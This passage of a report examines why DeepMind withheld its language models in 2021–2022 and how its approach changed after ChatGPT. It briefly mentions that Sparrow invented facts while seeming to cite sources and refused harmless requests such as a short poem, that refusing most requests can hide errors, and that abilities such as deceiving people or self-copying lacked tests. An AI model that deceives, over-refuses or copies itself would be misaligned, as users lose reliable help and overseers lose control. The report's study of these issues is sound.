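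The paper's results support Irving. Reinforcement learning had made some biases worse, Sparrow was no safer than before on five rules, and it could invent facts while appearing to cite a source. In a public product, such inventions might have been more dangerous than an ordinary chatbot's, because the evidence made people more trusting. In the accuracy test, participants found Sparrow trustworthy in 69% of conversations, compared with 54% for prompted Chinchilla.

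As with Gopher, these reasons did not rule out a small trial, which could also have involved the wider range of people DeepMind wanted to help improve the rules.

By January 2023, DeepMind was considering a limited release. Hassabis told Time that Sparrow might enter a "private beta", a trial for invited users, at some point that year. The magazine reported that DeepMind was taking its time to work on features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources. "It's right to be cautious on that front," Hassabis said. Sparrow had been showing its sources since September 2022, so the remaining work was presumably to make them more reliable.

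It is unclear whether the plan came before ChatGPT. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, dates his interview with Hassabis to November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the article compares Sparrow with ChatGPT, so at least part of that passage must have been written after the release.

Expectations grew over the next two months. In February, Fulterer (2023) reported in *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*, an interview for the Swiss newspaper NZZ, that DeepMind was now working on competing with ChatGPT. In March, Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023) reported that Sparrow would be "released more widely" that year, citing Hassabis's remarks to Time, which had reported only that DeepMind was considering a private trial.

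In September 2023, Hassabis told Time, "We didn't release Sparrow in the end as a stand-alone model." He did not explain what had happened to the private beta. By then he was running Google DeepMind, which had been formed that April from DeepMind and Google's other AI laboratory and was developing a model called Gemini. He said the company had used what it learned from Sparrow about making models follow rules.

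Hassabis also claimed that DeepMind had reduced the error rate from 10% to 1% over time. The context suggests that he meant failures to follow rules, but he did not say which model or test the figures came from. The starting figure is close to Sparrow's 8%, but without those details outsiders could not tell whether the two measured the same thing. A chatbot can also achieve a low error rate by refusing most requests. Hassabis acknowledged that DeepMind knew how to make a model accurate or creative but still found it hard to do both.

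## What reasons did DeepMind and Demis Hassabis give for caution?

DeepMind did not explain in the model cards for Gopher and Chinchilla why it kept the models private. Hassabis gave the company's fullest public explanations in interviews. Between November 2022 and March 2023 he warned about careless competitors and unreliable chatbots, and he began to question whether AI companies should keep publishing their research so freely.

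### The interview in TIME

In a TIME profile published on 12 January 2023, Hassabis said, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," rejecting an old Facebook motto that encouraged engineers to release products first and fix problems later. He believed that AI was close to producing tools that could deeply damage civilisation, and he urged his competitors to take more care. He compared some people in the field to experimentalists, "many of whom don't realize they're holding dangerous material", and said that the public were their guinea pigs.

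This warning covers two dangers. A developer can release a faulty product too early, or release one that works well but that people use to do harm. TIME gave an example of the second danger: researchers designing new drugs had found that their AI system could easily be repurposed to design deadly chemicals. More testing helps with faults but may do little about misuse, because a better drug-design system could also be better at finding poisons. Hassabis did not say which danger worried him more or name the developers he had in mind.

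He also complained about "the freeloaders, or people who are reading but not contributing" to the field's shared knowledge. He included nation states among them but declined to name any. TIME took him to mean that the industry might soon have to stop publishing its findings. Since nobody outside DeepMind could use Gopher or Chinchilla, freeloaders could benefit mainly from the company's papers, so Hassabis was questioning its practice of publishing them.

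Perrigo, who interviewed Hassabis, dates the remarks about moving fast and about dangerous material to November 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Readers in January 2023 could easily have taken the interview as a reply to ChatGPT, because the profile discusses the chatbot's success the month before. A later TIME article on Google DeepMind also quoted Hassabis from a 2022 conversation with the magazine. Perrigo did not date the comments on freeloaders or Sparrow, so some of these could have come from a later exchange.

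The date shows that Hassabis did not invent his caution to excuse losing to ChatGPT. Colin Murdoch, DeepMind's chief business officer, had made a similar argument earlier in 2022. At a conference in London, he was asked what the company had learned from a dispute over its use of patient records from the Royal Free, a London hospital. IoT World Today's *AI Summit 2022* reported his reply that DeepMind needed to review its projects step by step and that deploying AI responsibly was too important to rush. Caution carried less commercial risk for DeepMind then, however, because no rival's chatbot yet threatened Google's business.

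### What Hassabis said after ChatGPT

Fulterer interviewed Hassabis during the World Economic Forum in Davos, and NZZ published the interview on 6 February 2023. He told her that the public's reaction to ChatGPT had surprised him more than the program had, because Google and DeepMind were researching similar systems but had not released them.

Fulterer suggested that the two companies had held back over security concerns. Hassabis neither accepted nor rejected that phrase, but talked about reliability. He said such systems sometimes give false answers, which is tolerable in a chatbot meant for entertainment but not in one that gives medical advice. He added that nobody can fully test a system that learns, so an error rate of zero would be very hard to reach. If so, a developer can't wait for complete testing and has to decide how many errors are acceptable for each use. Hassabis raised that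 question but did not propose a limit. He said the company was still working out what its own product must be able to do before it could be released to the public.

Hassabis gave a similar account of the period at MWC, a mobile industry trade show. According to ChannelNews' *MWC*, he said people had proved ready to use systems with obvious flaws, whereas his side had thought "maybe they're not ready for primetime".

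In March 2023 Hassabis told Axios that developers had to be "bold and responsible" and should analyse benefits and risks before every release. He thought they could put some safeguards in place beforehand instead of repairing the damage afterwards. The Gopher team had argued for dealing with many harms after training, which is compatible with his view because developers can still do so before release. Hassabis praised open-source software for speeding up science, citing AlphaFold, but said it was no "panacea".

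Axios also raised the possibility that Google had held back its chatbots for fear of undermining its own search engine. Hassabis denied that this played any part and said the company was being responsible, but he conceded that "of course, you have to respond to the current dynamics".

### The Institutional Review Committee

The ethics board that debated whether to publish Chinchilla was DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee (IRC), chaired by Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief operating officer. In her May 2022 essay *Building a culture of pioneering responsibly*, Ibrahim recalled that after joining DeepMind in 2018 she had formalised a leadership group that advised on the risks and social effects of research. She let it meet several times before giving it a name or an objective, so that members would speak candidly. This group was apparently the IRC, though she did not name it in the essay.

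Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues (2022) wrote in *How our principles helped define AlphaFold’s release* that the committee met every two weeks to assess projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating members included machine learning researchers, ethicists, engineers and specialists in safety, security and policy. They could suggest that researchers change their work, slow it down or consult people outside the company.

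Ibrahim told TIME that DeepMind's executives, not the IRC, made the final decision on any disagreement. Research ethics committees at many universities and companies have more formal power. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, they review a study before it begins and can reject it unless the researchers change the design. In their public accounts, DeepMind's leaders did not claim that the IRC could block a project against the executives' wishes. The IRC's members all seem to have come from inside the company.

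DeepMind described one committee decision in detail, the release of AlphaFold. Before deciding, the company consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields such as biology, biosecurity and human rights. They concluded that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to do harm with proteins, because many practical obstacles would remain, and many of them argued that free access would bring the greatest benefit. DeepMind had considered leaving out low-confidence predictions, but the experts persuaded it to include them with clear labels. The IRC then endorsed the release, and by September 2022 the company knew of no harm or misuse.

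The public knows much less about how the IRC dealt with language models. Hassabis said the IRC had debated Chinchilla, but he did not say who took which side or whether the executives had to settle the matter. DeepMind reported no comparable consultation in the model cards for Gopher or Chinchilla.

DeepMind still had a committee of this kind after it merged with Google's other AI laboratory. In TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind’s approach to AI safety* (2023), two months after the merger, Ibrahim described an internal review committee with much the same mix of professions. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, the company's "longstanding internal review group" is now called the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Ibrahim chairs it with Helen King, a vice president.

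### Could DeepMind hold Alphabet to its principles?

The IRC could advise DeepMind, but Alphabet owned it. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 for about $500 million. Hassabis told TIME that he had turned down a higher offer from Facebook partly because Google was "very happy to accept" DeepMind's ethical red lines as part of the deal. These included a ban on using its technology for weapons or surveillance. Alan Eustace, the Google executive who led the search that found DeepMind, recalled Hassabis raising the long-term dangers of AI in their first conversation.

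Press reports at the time of the sale described an independent ethics board that would enforce the red lines. When TIME asked whether the board existed, Hassabis said that the matter was "all confidential" and that DeepMind's ethics structures had evolved since then.

DeepMind's founders had also tried to win more independence from Alphabet. They proposed a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use, so that no single company would control very powerful AI. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff the negotiations were over. He also said an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). It is unclear how that board and the IRC were meant to divide the work.

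TIME noted that neither company had disclosed what legal power DeepMind had to stop Alphabet from crossing the red lines. Ibrahim answered that DeepMind operated "with a lot of freedom" and had its own review process. When TIME asked what would happen if the two companies' leaders disagreed, or if someone crossed a red line, she said only, "We haven't had that issue yet."

Paris Marx, who hosts the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, told TIME that large corporations, including DeepMind's owner, have to maximise value for shareholders. Marx was disputing Hassabis's hope that advanced AI would spread wealth widely, and thought society lacked political will, not technology. Hassabis said he wanted the benefits to reach as many people as possible and liked the idea of a universal basic income, but did not explain how such a system would come about. Marx's argument also applies to caution about releasing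 models, because a company that must put its shareholders first can hold a product back only while it can afford to.

The red lines on weapons and surveillance did not last. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that in February 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 it agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Google to reconsider.

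Hassabis told Perrigo in 2025 that he had not compromised. He said that the world had become more dangerous and that anyone could now download capable models, so DeepMind ought to help governments in areas such as cyber defence. He said DeepMind still held to its basic principle that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Because he defended the change, DeepMind and its owner had no public dispute that would have shown whether DeepMind had a right to refuse. Hassabis had valued the condition enough to turn down more money for it, but it was gone within eleven years of the sale.

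### How well the reasons fit what DeepMind did

Outsiders cannot know the private motives of Hassabis or his colleagues, but they can compare the possible explanations with what DeepMind did. For each explanation, the table shows what the company would probably have done if that had been its only reason for caution.

| Explanation | Let the public use the models? | Let selected outside researchers use them? | Publish the methods in detail? |
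|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved flaws | Not yet | Yes, to help find the flaws | Yes |
| Fear of misuse | No | Perhaps, with checks | Not if they would help others build dangerous models |
| A research mission without a product | No need to | Yes, so that others could check the results | Yes |
| Competition | Only if it helped the business | No | No |
| What DeepMind did in 2021 and 2022 | No | No | Yes |

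None of the explanations fits all three of DeepMind's choices, so the company probably had more than one reason. Different people there may have had different reasons.

There is strong evidence that unsolved flaws kept DeepMind from deploying Sparrow. Geoffrey Irving gave this reason two months before ChatGPT's release, and DeepMind's own tests supported his account. Flaws also help to explain why DeepMind treated AlphaFold differently. AlphaFold gives a confidence level for each part of a prediction, which the biologists DeepMind consulted considered essential for responsible use. Gopher made factual mistakes and then generated text denying uncertainty about any of its answers. But flaws were a poor reason to deny access to researchers who could have helped find them.

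Fear of misuse fits DeepMind's decision to withhold the weights. Publishing the method but not the model offered some protection against individuals and small groups, who might have run a copy of Chinchilla but could not have afforded to train one. It offered much less against unscrupulous companies and hostile states, the readers Hassabis said he worried about. He defended the Chinchilla paper by saying that others already knew about the effect, but that does not explain why DeepMind described Flamingo's design in enough detail for outsiders to rebuild it. His complaint about freeloaders is weak evidence that he feared misuse, because a company could resent rivals who read its papers and publish nothing in return even if those rivals were harmless.

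DeepMind saw itself as a research company, which explains why it published detailed papers but offered no commercial service. Hassabis told Perrigo that he saw himself as a scientist first, and Koray Kavukcuoglu had said in 2021 that selling Gopher was not the focus at that point. But a company with a scientific mission would normally want to give other scientists the model. Ibrahim told TNW that DeepMind tested its results through peer review, but outside reviewers could not rerun Gopher's tests. Cost may partly explain why DeepMind didn't share the model, because unlike OpenAI, it would have had to provide chips and staff for outside users without any income from them.

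Competition could explain why DeepMind refused even limited access, and the company came close to saying so when it called Flamingo's code and data "proprietary". The Chinchilla paper is harder to interpret. TIME presented it as a sign that DeepMind was subject to competitive pressure, and a laboratory may well publish impressive results to build its reputation and attract staff. But the paper also told rivals how to train better models for the same money, which a company interested only in beating them would not have done. Axios cited no evidence for the suspicion that Google was protecting its search engine. That motive is plausible for Sparrow, which answered factual questions directly, but much less so for Flamingo.

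The strongest sign of competitive pressure is the change in DeepMind's plans. In September 2022 Irving said that Sparrow was not close to becoming a product. By February 2023 DeepMind was working on a competitor to ChatGPT, although Hassabis was still telling Fulterer that such systems gave false answers and that nobody could fully test them. The public's response to ChatGPT had shown that people would accept these flaws, which may have changed DeepMind's judgement as well as its incentives. If the idea of a private trial of Sparrow came before ChatGPT, competition only sped up something DeepMind was already considering. In June 2026, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis described "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories.

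## What did keeping the models private prevent, and what did it cost?

DeepMind withheld the weights of its four models but published most of what it learned from building them. Keeping the weights private stopped the public from misusing these models and most researchers from testing them. It did not stop other developers from catching up. Drawing on DeepMind's method, Meta released a model of about the same size and quality as Chinchilla eleven months after the Chinchilla paper.

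### Weights and knowledge

Someone who knows how to build a model but doesn't have its weights must pay to train it before they can run it. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta trained LLaMA-65B, its counterpart to Chinchilla, on 2,048 graphics processors for about 21 days, or roughly a million processor-hours. Large companies could afford this, so withholding the weights did little to hold them back.

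Knowledge can also spread without a full recipe. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, covers GPT-3 and eight similar models, and dates Gopher to seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips for such a model. Rethink Priorities concluded that they seem to have held back because they did not realise how useful these models were or how predictably they improved with scale. If so, a developer helps its competitors merely by announcing that a large model works, and helps them more by publishing the training settings.

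### What the private weights prevented

Because DeepMind kept the weights private, outsiders could not use the models to produce scams or propaganda, or undo Sparrow's training to follow its rules. No leak of any of the four models, or misuse of one by an outsider, is publicly known.

The absence of known misuse proves little about whether the models were dangerous, because outsiders had no access to them. Unlike OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, DeepMind's policy produced no evidence about misuse.

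How much harm the policy prevented depends on what else criminals could have used. GPT-3 was available only under OpenAI's supervision, but in May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, which Rethink Priorities counts as equal to GPT-3. Anyone who obtained OPT-175B's weights could run it unsupervised. Such models may have been good enough for crude spam or propaganda.

Chinchilla would still have been a better tool. As late as February 2023, Touvron and colleagues judged that none of the large open models of 2022, including OPT, BLOOM and GLM-130B, could compete with it. The table shows how long outsiders waited for a comparable alternative to each DeepMind system.

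| DeepMind's system | Announced | Comparable system outside DeepMind | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2021 | LLaMA-65B, February 2023 | 14 months |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | LLaMA-65B, February 2023 | 11 months |
| Flamingo | April 2022 | IDEFICS-80B, August 2023 | 16 months |
| Sparrow | September 2022 | ChatGPT, November 2022 (no weights) | 2 months |

For Gopher, the wait was 26 months, counting from the end of training. Such waits were useful if society used them to prepare. But DeepMind probably shortened them by publishing its methods in papers, which reduced the protection it got from withholding the weights.

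### How Meta used the Chinchilla result

Touvron and colleagues at Meta described their approach as "inspired by the Chinchilla scaling laws", and their largest model, LLaMA-65B, closely resembles Chinchilla. Both have 80 layers, represent each token with 8,192 numbers and were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. LLaMA-65B differs in that Meta added architectural improvements from Google's PaLM and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo and used only publicly available text.

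Meta also wanted models that needed little compute to run, so it trained its smaller ones on far more than Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. Touvron and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion tokens, about 150 per parameter. The 13-billion-parameter model could run on a single graphics processor, yet it came close to Chinchilla on several tests.

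| Test (results published by February 2023) | Gopher | Chinchilla | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, general knowledge, no examples given | 43.5 | 55.4 | 56.6 | 68.2 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about a passage | 79.3 | 83.7 | 78.1 | 85.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing the likeliest continuation | 79.2 | 80.8 | 79.2 | 84.2 |
| WinoGrande, working out what a pronoun refers to | 70.1 | 74.9 | 73.0 | 77.0 |

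Chinchilla kept a lead of a few points over Meta's LLaMA on the MMLU exam questions. Touvron and colleagues suspected that this was because Meta had trained on only 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while DeepMind and Google had used up to two terabytes of books. DeepMind's private dataset may therefore have protected part of its advantage after the method had spread.

DeepMind's paper appears to have influenced Meta. In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, an attempt to replicate GPT-3. Nine months later its best model had just over a third as many parameters, and its researchers cited DeepMind's result to explain why size alone was a poor guide to performance. Meta might have found the same result without the paper, since Hassabis said that others already knew about the effect.

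Two teams later repeated the Chinchilla paper's measurements without needing the model's weights. Anil and colleagues did so while building Google's PaLM 2, and Bi and colleagues while building a model for the Chinese company DeepSeek.

By July 2024 Meta considered its largest open model competitive with the best closed ones, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta had trained it with almost fifty times as much compute as the largest Llama 2 model from the year before. The Chinchilla paper helped Meta use its compute well, but the later gains depended heavily on how much more compute Meta could buy.

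### People who moved

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, including lessons from unpublished failed experiments. Arthur Mensch, who co-wrote the Chinchilla paper, co-founded the French company Mistral AI in 2023 with Timothée Lacroix and Guillaume Lample, who co-wrote the LLaMA paper. Mistral then released the weights of several of its models.

Ethan Perez was the first author of DeepMind's February 2022 paper on using one language model to provoke another. By December he had co-written a paper from Anthropic, a rival AI company. Neither his career nor Mensch's is evidence that anyone passed on secrets, and Mensch's most valuable knowledge about training may well have been the scaling result, which DeepMind had already published. But keeping a model's weights on company servers does not stop researchers from taking what they know elsewhere, and one experienced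 researcher can be worth more to a new laboratory than a copy of an ageing model.

### Sparrow and ChatGPT

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, 69 days after DeepMind announced Sparrow. Like DeepMind, OpenAI had used human feedback to train its chatbot. But ChatGPT can't have been based on the Sparrow paper, because ten weeks is too short a time to read the paper, collect tens of thousands of human judgements and train a new chatbot on them.

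Sparrow's central technique, training a program on people's preferences, came from a method that OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published together in 2017. OpenAI applied it to summarization in 2020 and to following instructions in March 2022. Anthropic also used it in 2022 to train a helpful and harmless assistant. DeepMind's rivals therefore already had the technique, and experience using it, when DeepMind published Sparrow.

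DeepMind's caution therefore delayed the public's first encounter with a chatbot of this kind only slightly, but it also affected which chatbot people used first. Unlike ChatGPT, Sparrow showed sources for its answers, though not always reliably. An early trial of Sparrow might have led users to expect evidence from a chatbot. It might also have pushed OpenAI to release ChatGPT sooner, and there is no way to tell from later events which effect would have been stronger.

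### Did Sparrow's safety methods spread?

Anthropic published its own method for training a chatbot on written standards three months after the Sparrow paper. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful replies. Their method has four steps:

1. A model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful answers a hostile request, often harmfully.
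2. The same model criticises its answer by a written principle, chosen at random, and rewrites it. It does this four times.
3. Anthropic trains a second model on the rewritten answers.
4. The second model writes pairs of answers, and a language model picks the less harmful answer in each pair by one of the principles. These choices, mixed with human judgements of helpfulness, train the preference model that supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

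| | Sparrow | Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written standards | 23 rules | 16 principles about harm |
| Who judged whether a reply was harmful | Paid participants | A language model |
| Data on harm | 14,576 adversarial conversations | 182,831 comparisons |
| Human comparisons of general quality or helpfulness | About 73,000 | 135,296 |

Bai and colleagues acknowledged that Sparrow's division of harm into separate areas "has some commonality" with their use of principles, and that they had chosen their principles less carefully than DeepMind had chosen its rules. They also thanked Maja Trebacz, a co-author of the Sparrow paper, for comments on a draft.

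This is evidence that Anthropic's researchers knew of Sparrow, but not that they relied on it much. They presented their work as a sequel to Anthropic's earlier papers, and had probably begun it before DeepMind published Sparrow. They also disagreed with part of Sparrow's approach. DeepMind had found that specific rules helped people and classifiers to recognise harm. In Anthropic's tests, adding more principles did not clearly affect how harmless the rewritten answers were, though it made them more varied. Sparrow had refused to write even a short poem, whereas Anthropic wanted an assistant that explained its objections to a request instead of evading it.

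The link to DeepMind's other safety paper is at least as strong. Anthropic had a language model write about three-quarters of its hostile requests, much as Perez's team had done with Gopher, and Perez worked on the Anthropic project too. DeepMind's safety research reached a competitor within a year, through both papers and people, and Anthropic could use it without DeepMind's weights.

Publishing safety methods can be risky. Bai and colleagues warned that a technique for training models to follow written principles also makes it easier to train models to follow bad principles. Using fewer human judges could also lead developers to deploy systems that people have barely observed.

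### What outsiders could not test

Gopher and Chinchilla are missing from the most thorough independent comparison of language models of the time, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM). Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) announced HELM on 17 November 2022 in *Language Models are Changing AI*. CRFM complained that nobody compared language models by a single standard or looked at the full range of their social effects.

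*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 models from 12 organisations in 42 scenarios. For the 16 main scenarios, it measured accuracy and, where possible, six other qualities, such as bias and how well a model copes with typing errors. Before HELM, researchers had tested the average model on only 17.9% of the main scenarios. HELM raised this to 96.0% and used the same prompts for every model, which was important because small changes in a prompt's wording could move one model's accuracy on one test from 30% to 80%.

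Published scores from different companies are an unreliable basis for comparison, but outsiders had nothing else for DeepMind's models. When Touvron and colleagues claimed that LLaMA-65B matched Chinchilla, they had to take Chinchilla's scores from DeepMind's paper. They excluded BoolQ from the tests that LLaMA-65B won, but the scores they published show it ahead on that test too.

DeepMind's papers also give conflicting figures for Gopher's perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and only DeepMind can explain why. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each next word, so lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Hoffmann and colleagues give 7.16 for Chinchilla and 7.75 for Gopher, but Rae and colleagues had given 8.12 for Gopher on WikiText-103 and 7.75 on a different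 collection. Hoffmann's team may have copied the wrong figure, in which case Chinchilla's lead was larger than they reported, or they may have repeated the test under different conditions. Another laboratory could have settled the question in an afternoon if it had had access to Gopher.

Liang and colleagues could not access some models, so they left them out of HELM. They named the most prominent, which were Gopher, Chinchilla and three Google models including PaLM, and expected some of these to be quite accurate. Google had helped pay for HELM through a partnership with Stanford, but the partnership did not include access to Google's models.

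A company could keep a model private and still let outsiders test it for HELM. Anthropic gave the Stanford team access to an unreleased 52-billion-parameter model, and Microsoft and Nvidia did the same with a version of their 530-billion-parameter model. Both did very well, and the team found that open models were clearly less accurate than the rest. But the larger model's accuracy on questions about stories dropped from 72.6% to 38.9% when the testers made changes such as adding typing errors. Nobody outside DeepMind could find out whether Chinchilla had the same weakness.

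### Outsiders who did reach the models

Chinchilla's model card named no intended users outside DeepMind, but in 2022 the company let a few writers work with the model. For *Co-Writing Screenplays and Theatre Scripts with Language Models*, Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2022) used it to build a tool called Dramatron and invited 15 theatre and film professionals to write with it. They paid each participant £100 an hour, usually for one session of about two hours.

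Dramatron was software for writing plays with Chinchilla, which, like Gopher, could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, far less than a play. The writer began with a one- or two-sentence summary of the story. From this Chinchilla produced a title and a list of characters, then a plot divided into scenes, then descriptions of the places, and finally the dialogue for each scene. The software put the earlier results into each new prompt so that the last scene could still fit the original idea. At every stage the writer could edit the text, ask for a new version or have the model continue.

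The writers found Dramatron useful for inspiration but complained of repetitive dialogue and characters without motives. Several noticed sexism. In some scripts the leading characters were men and all the supporting characters women, or a woman had no role except in relation to others. "I am less sexist than the computer," one participant said. The writers found this pattern because they were using the model for a particular job. DeepMind's own test of gender bias in Chinchilla had examined whether the model could identify whom a pronoun referred to, which would not reveal it.

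Mirowski and colleagues changed Dramatron as the sessions went on, for example by letting writers edit the dialogue and rewriting one prompt to avoid plagiarism. None of the changes they list dealt with the stereotypes, which came from Chinchilla. A theatre company performed five of the scripts at a festival in Edmonton, Canada, in August 2022.

A separate committee on research with human participants also approved the study. Academics from outside DeepMind sat on that committee and chaired it, an independent check that the Institutional Review Committee apparently lacked.

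A public contest gave outsiders another kind of access. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest, which offered prizes for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Entrants developed their tasks on the GPT-3 models. The organisers then tested the tasks on models that entrants could not use, including Gopher and Chinchilla, which DeepMind provided. The models' privacy was useful to the organisers because it guarded against tasks that merely exploited some quirk of GPT-3.

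Of 99 entries, 11 won a prize. One winning task asks the model to repeat a sentence that contains a spelling mistake. People had no trouble with it, but larger models were more likely to correct the mistake, apparently because they had learned more firmly what a normal sentence looks like. Another redefines a symbol, such as setting π to 462, and asks a question that depends on the new value. On most of the winning tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones in most of the model families the organisers tested, including models from different companies.

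Gopher was the largest model in the contest, but it was too small to show the whole pattern. Wei, Kim and Tay (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, repeated the tasks on Google's PaLM, which was almost twice Gopher's size and had about five times the training compute. Performance still fell steadily with scale on only four of the eleven tasks. On six, it fell and then rose again in the largest model, and on one it improved throughout. Tests on small public models can therefore mislead researchers about the faults of a large private one, and in this case it took people with access to PaLM to discover that.

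### The case for supervised access

Liang and colleagues recommended that developers keep the weights but let outside researchers test the model under the developer's supervision. They described this as a form of structured access, citing Shevlane. The developer can run tests that others submit, give approved researchers a private API, or invite people to work with the model, as DeepMind did with the playwrights.

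Researchers can measure a model's accuracy or bias from its answers alone, without owning a copy. A scammer needs cheap, unmonitored use over a long period, which a supervised trial does not provide. Supervised trials can therefore offer most of the scientific benefit of sharing a model with little of the danger. DeepMind also planned to correct many harms after training, which depended on finding them first.

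Running the HELM evaluation on Chinchilla would have taken little computing. HELM processed about 12.2 billion tokens across its 30 models, or about 400 million for each. At about 140 billion operations per token, Chinchilla would have needed roughly 6 × 10¹⁹ operations for the whole evaluation, a ten-thousandth of its training compute. The larger burden would probably have been the staff needed to build an interface, check applications and answer questions.

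A developer might also fear that access would lead to a leak, which is a real danger when researchers receive the weights. Meta at first gave LLaMA only to people who applied for it, and within about two weeks someone had posted the files on the internet. The risk is much smaller when the weights stay on the developer's computers. Outsiders can still learn some details through an interface, such as the sizes of the GPT-3 models, but DeepMind had already published that kind of information about its own models.

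Critics of the developers worry instead that the company chooses its examiners. It can turn away hostile researchers, forbid certain questions or stop a study that is going badly, and then advertise the remaining results as independent. Personal connections also help researchers get access. Liang and colleagues admitted that they had relied on their centre's relationships with developers, and that influential tests tend to come from rich and powerful institutions. Perez, who had worked with DeepMind on Gopher, helped organise the contest that received access to it. Developers could answer part of this criticism by publishing rules for choosing applicants and promising not to veto results.

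Supervised access that shows researchers only a model's answers also prevents them from retraining it, examining its internal workings or searching its training data for test questions. Liang and colleagues could not tell how much overlap between training data and test questions had inflated their results, even for models they could run. Researchers could have checked this for Gopher and Chinchilla only if DeepMind had also let them inspect MassiveText, the models' training data.

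## How did DeepMind's practice change after ChatGPT?

Google announced a public chatbot within three months of ChatGPT's release, then merged DeepMind with its other AI laboratory to build better ones. From December 2023 the public could use DeepMind's most important models, sold under the name Gemini, but the company became less open about how it built them. In September 2026 Google limited access to a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, and most paying customers had to wait 13 days to use it.

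### From Bard to Gemini

Google announced Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, in February 2023. That month, NZZ published Hassabis's warning that such systems gave false answers. In April, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put Hassabis in charge of the new laboratory, Google DeepMind. TIME described the merger as an attempt to streamline Google's work on powerful AI and ward off competitors.

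In January, Hassabis was still considering a trial of Sparrow for invited users. That September, he told the magazine that the merger had let the two groups move faster. The laboratory would continue its scientific research, he said, but would also improve people's daily lives through products. He said Google had six products with more than two billion users each, and asked what better way there was "to get AI out into the world".

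He later gave a more practical reason for the merger in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026). He said that even Google lacked the computing power for two projects of this size, so it had to pool its chips and staff on Gemini.

TIME also asked whether DeepMind had lost its independence in the merger. Hassabis said it was "very much the opposite", because DeepMind's ethics charter had helped shape the AI principles that now applied across Google. His reassurance depended on Google keeping those principles, and Google dropped its promise on weapons and surveillance 17 months later.

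In December 2023 Google announced Gemini, a family of models that could handle text, images and speech, and began running Bard on one of them. By February 2024 it was adding Gemini to almost all its products and had renamed Bard Gemini, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s Gemini is now in everything* (2024). The middle-sized model was free on the web, and the most powerful one cost $19.99 a month. People in Britain and the rest of Europe had to wait for the phone apps while Google talked to regulators.

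Some of DeepMind's private research reached the public through Gemini. Hassabis told TIME that Flamingo had influenced work on images and text across the industry, and that Gemini added several improvements to it.

### What Hassabis said about holding back

In 2026, Fortune suggested to Hassabis that Google had seemed "a little bit asleep at the wheel". He did not say whether he agreed, but replied that about 90% of the modern AI industry rested on technology or discoveries from DeepMind and Google Brain, and that running two groups had become complicated. Google had also needed a year to 18 months to rebuild its internal systems so that it could put new models into its products quickly.

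This explanation is about organisation, whereas in 2023 Hassabis said his side thought the systems might not be ready for the public. Both could be true, since a company can doubt a product and also lack an efficient way to launch it. But each explanation suited Google when he gave it. In 2023 the company had to explain why it was behind, and by 2026 it had a successful product and wanted credit for speed.

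In November 2022, Hassabis advised against moving fast and breaking things. He later told Fortune he was proud of "getting the shipping culture going", by which he meant taking calculated risks and releasing products fast, as Google had done 10 or 15 years earlier. He still said the company was careful about what it released.

He also came to see a benefit in ChatGPT's release. In the September 2023 interview he said that the "chatbot craze" had allowed politicians and the public to engage with the latest AI, and that British and American officials were now well informed. His remark suggests that a chatbot people could try did more to start a public discussion than DeepMind's 2021 survey of risks.

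In the same interview, three months before Google launched Gemini, TIME asked him whether any ability the model showed in testing would make him refuse to release it. He thought that point was probably several generations away. He was more concerned that nobody had good tests for dangerous abilities, such as deceiving people or copying itself between data centres. He wanted perhaps hundreds of tests that a government could approve, so that a model would receive something like a British safety mark before its release. He thought researchers had "a couple of years, probably, or more" to develop them.

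### More access, less detail about methods

By November 2025 the Gemini app had more than 650 million monthly users, and 13 million developers had built with Google's generative models (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*). By August 2026 its monthly users had passed 950 million.

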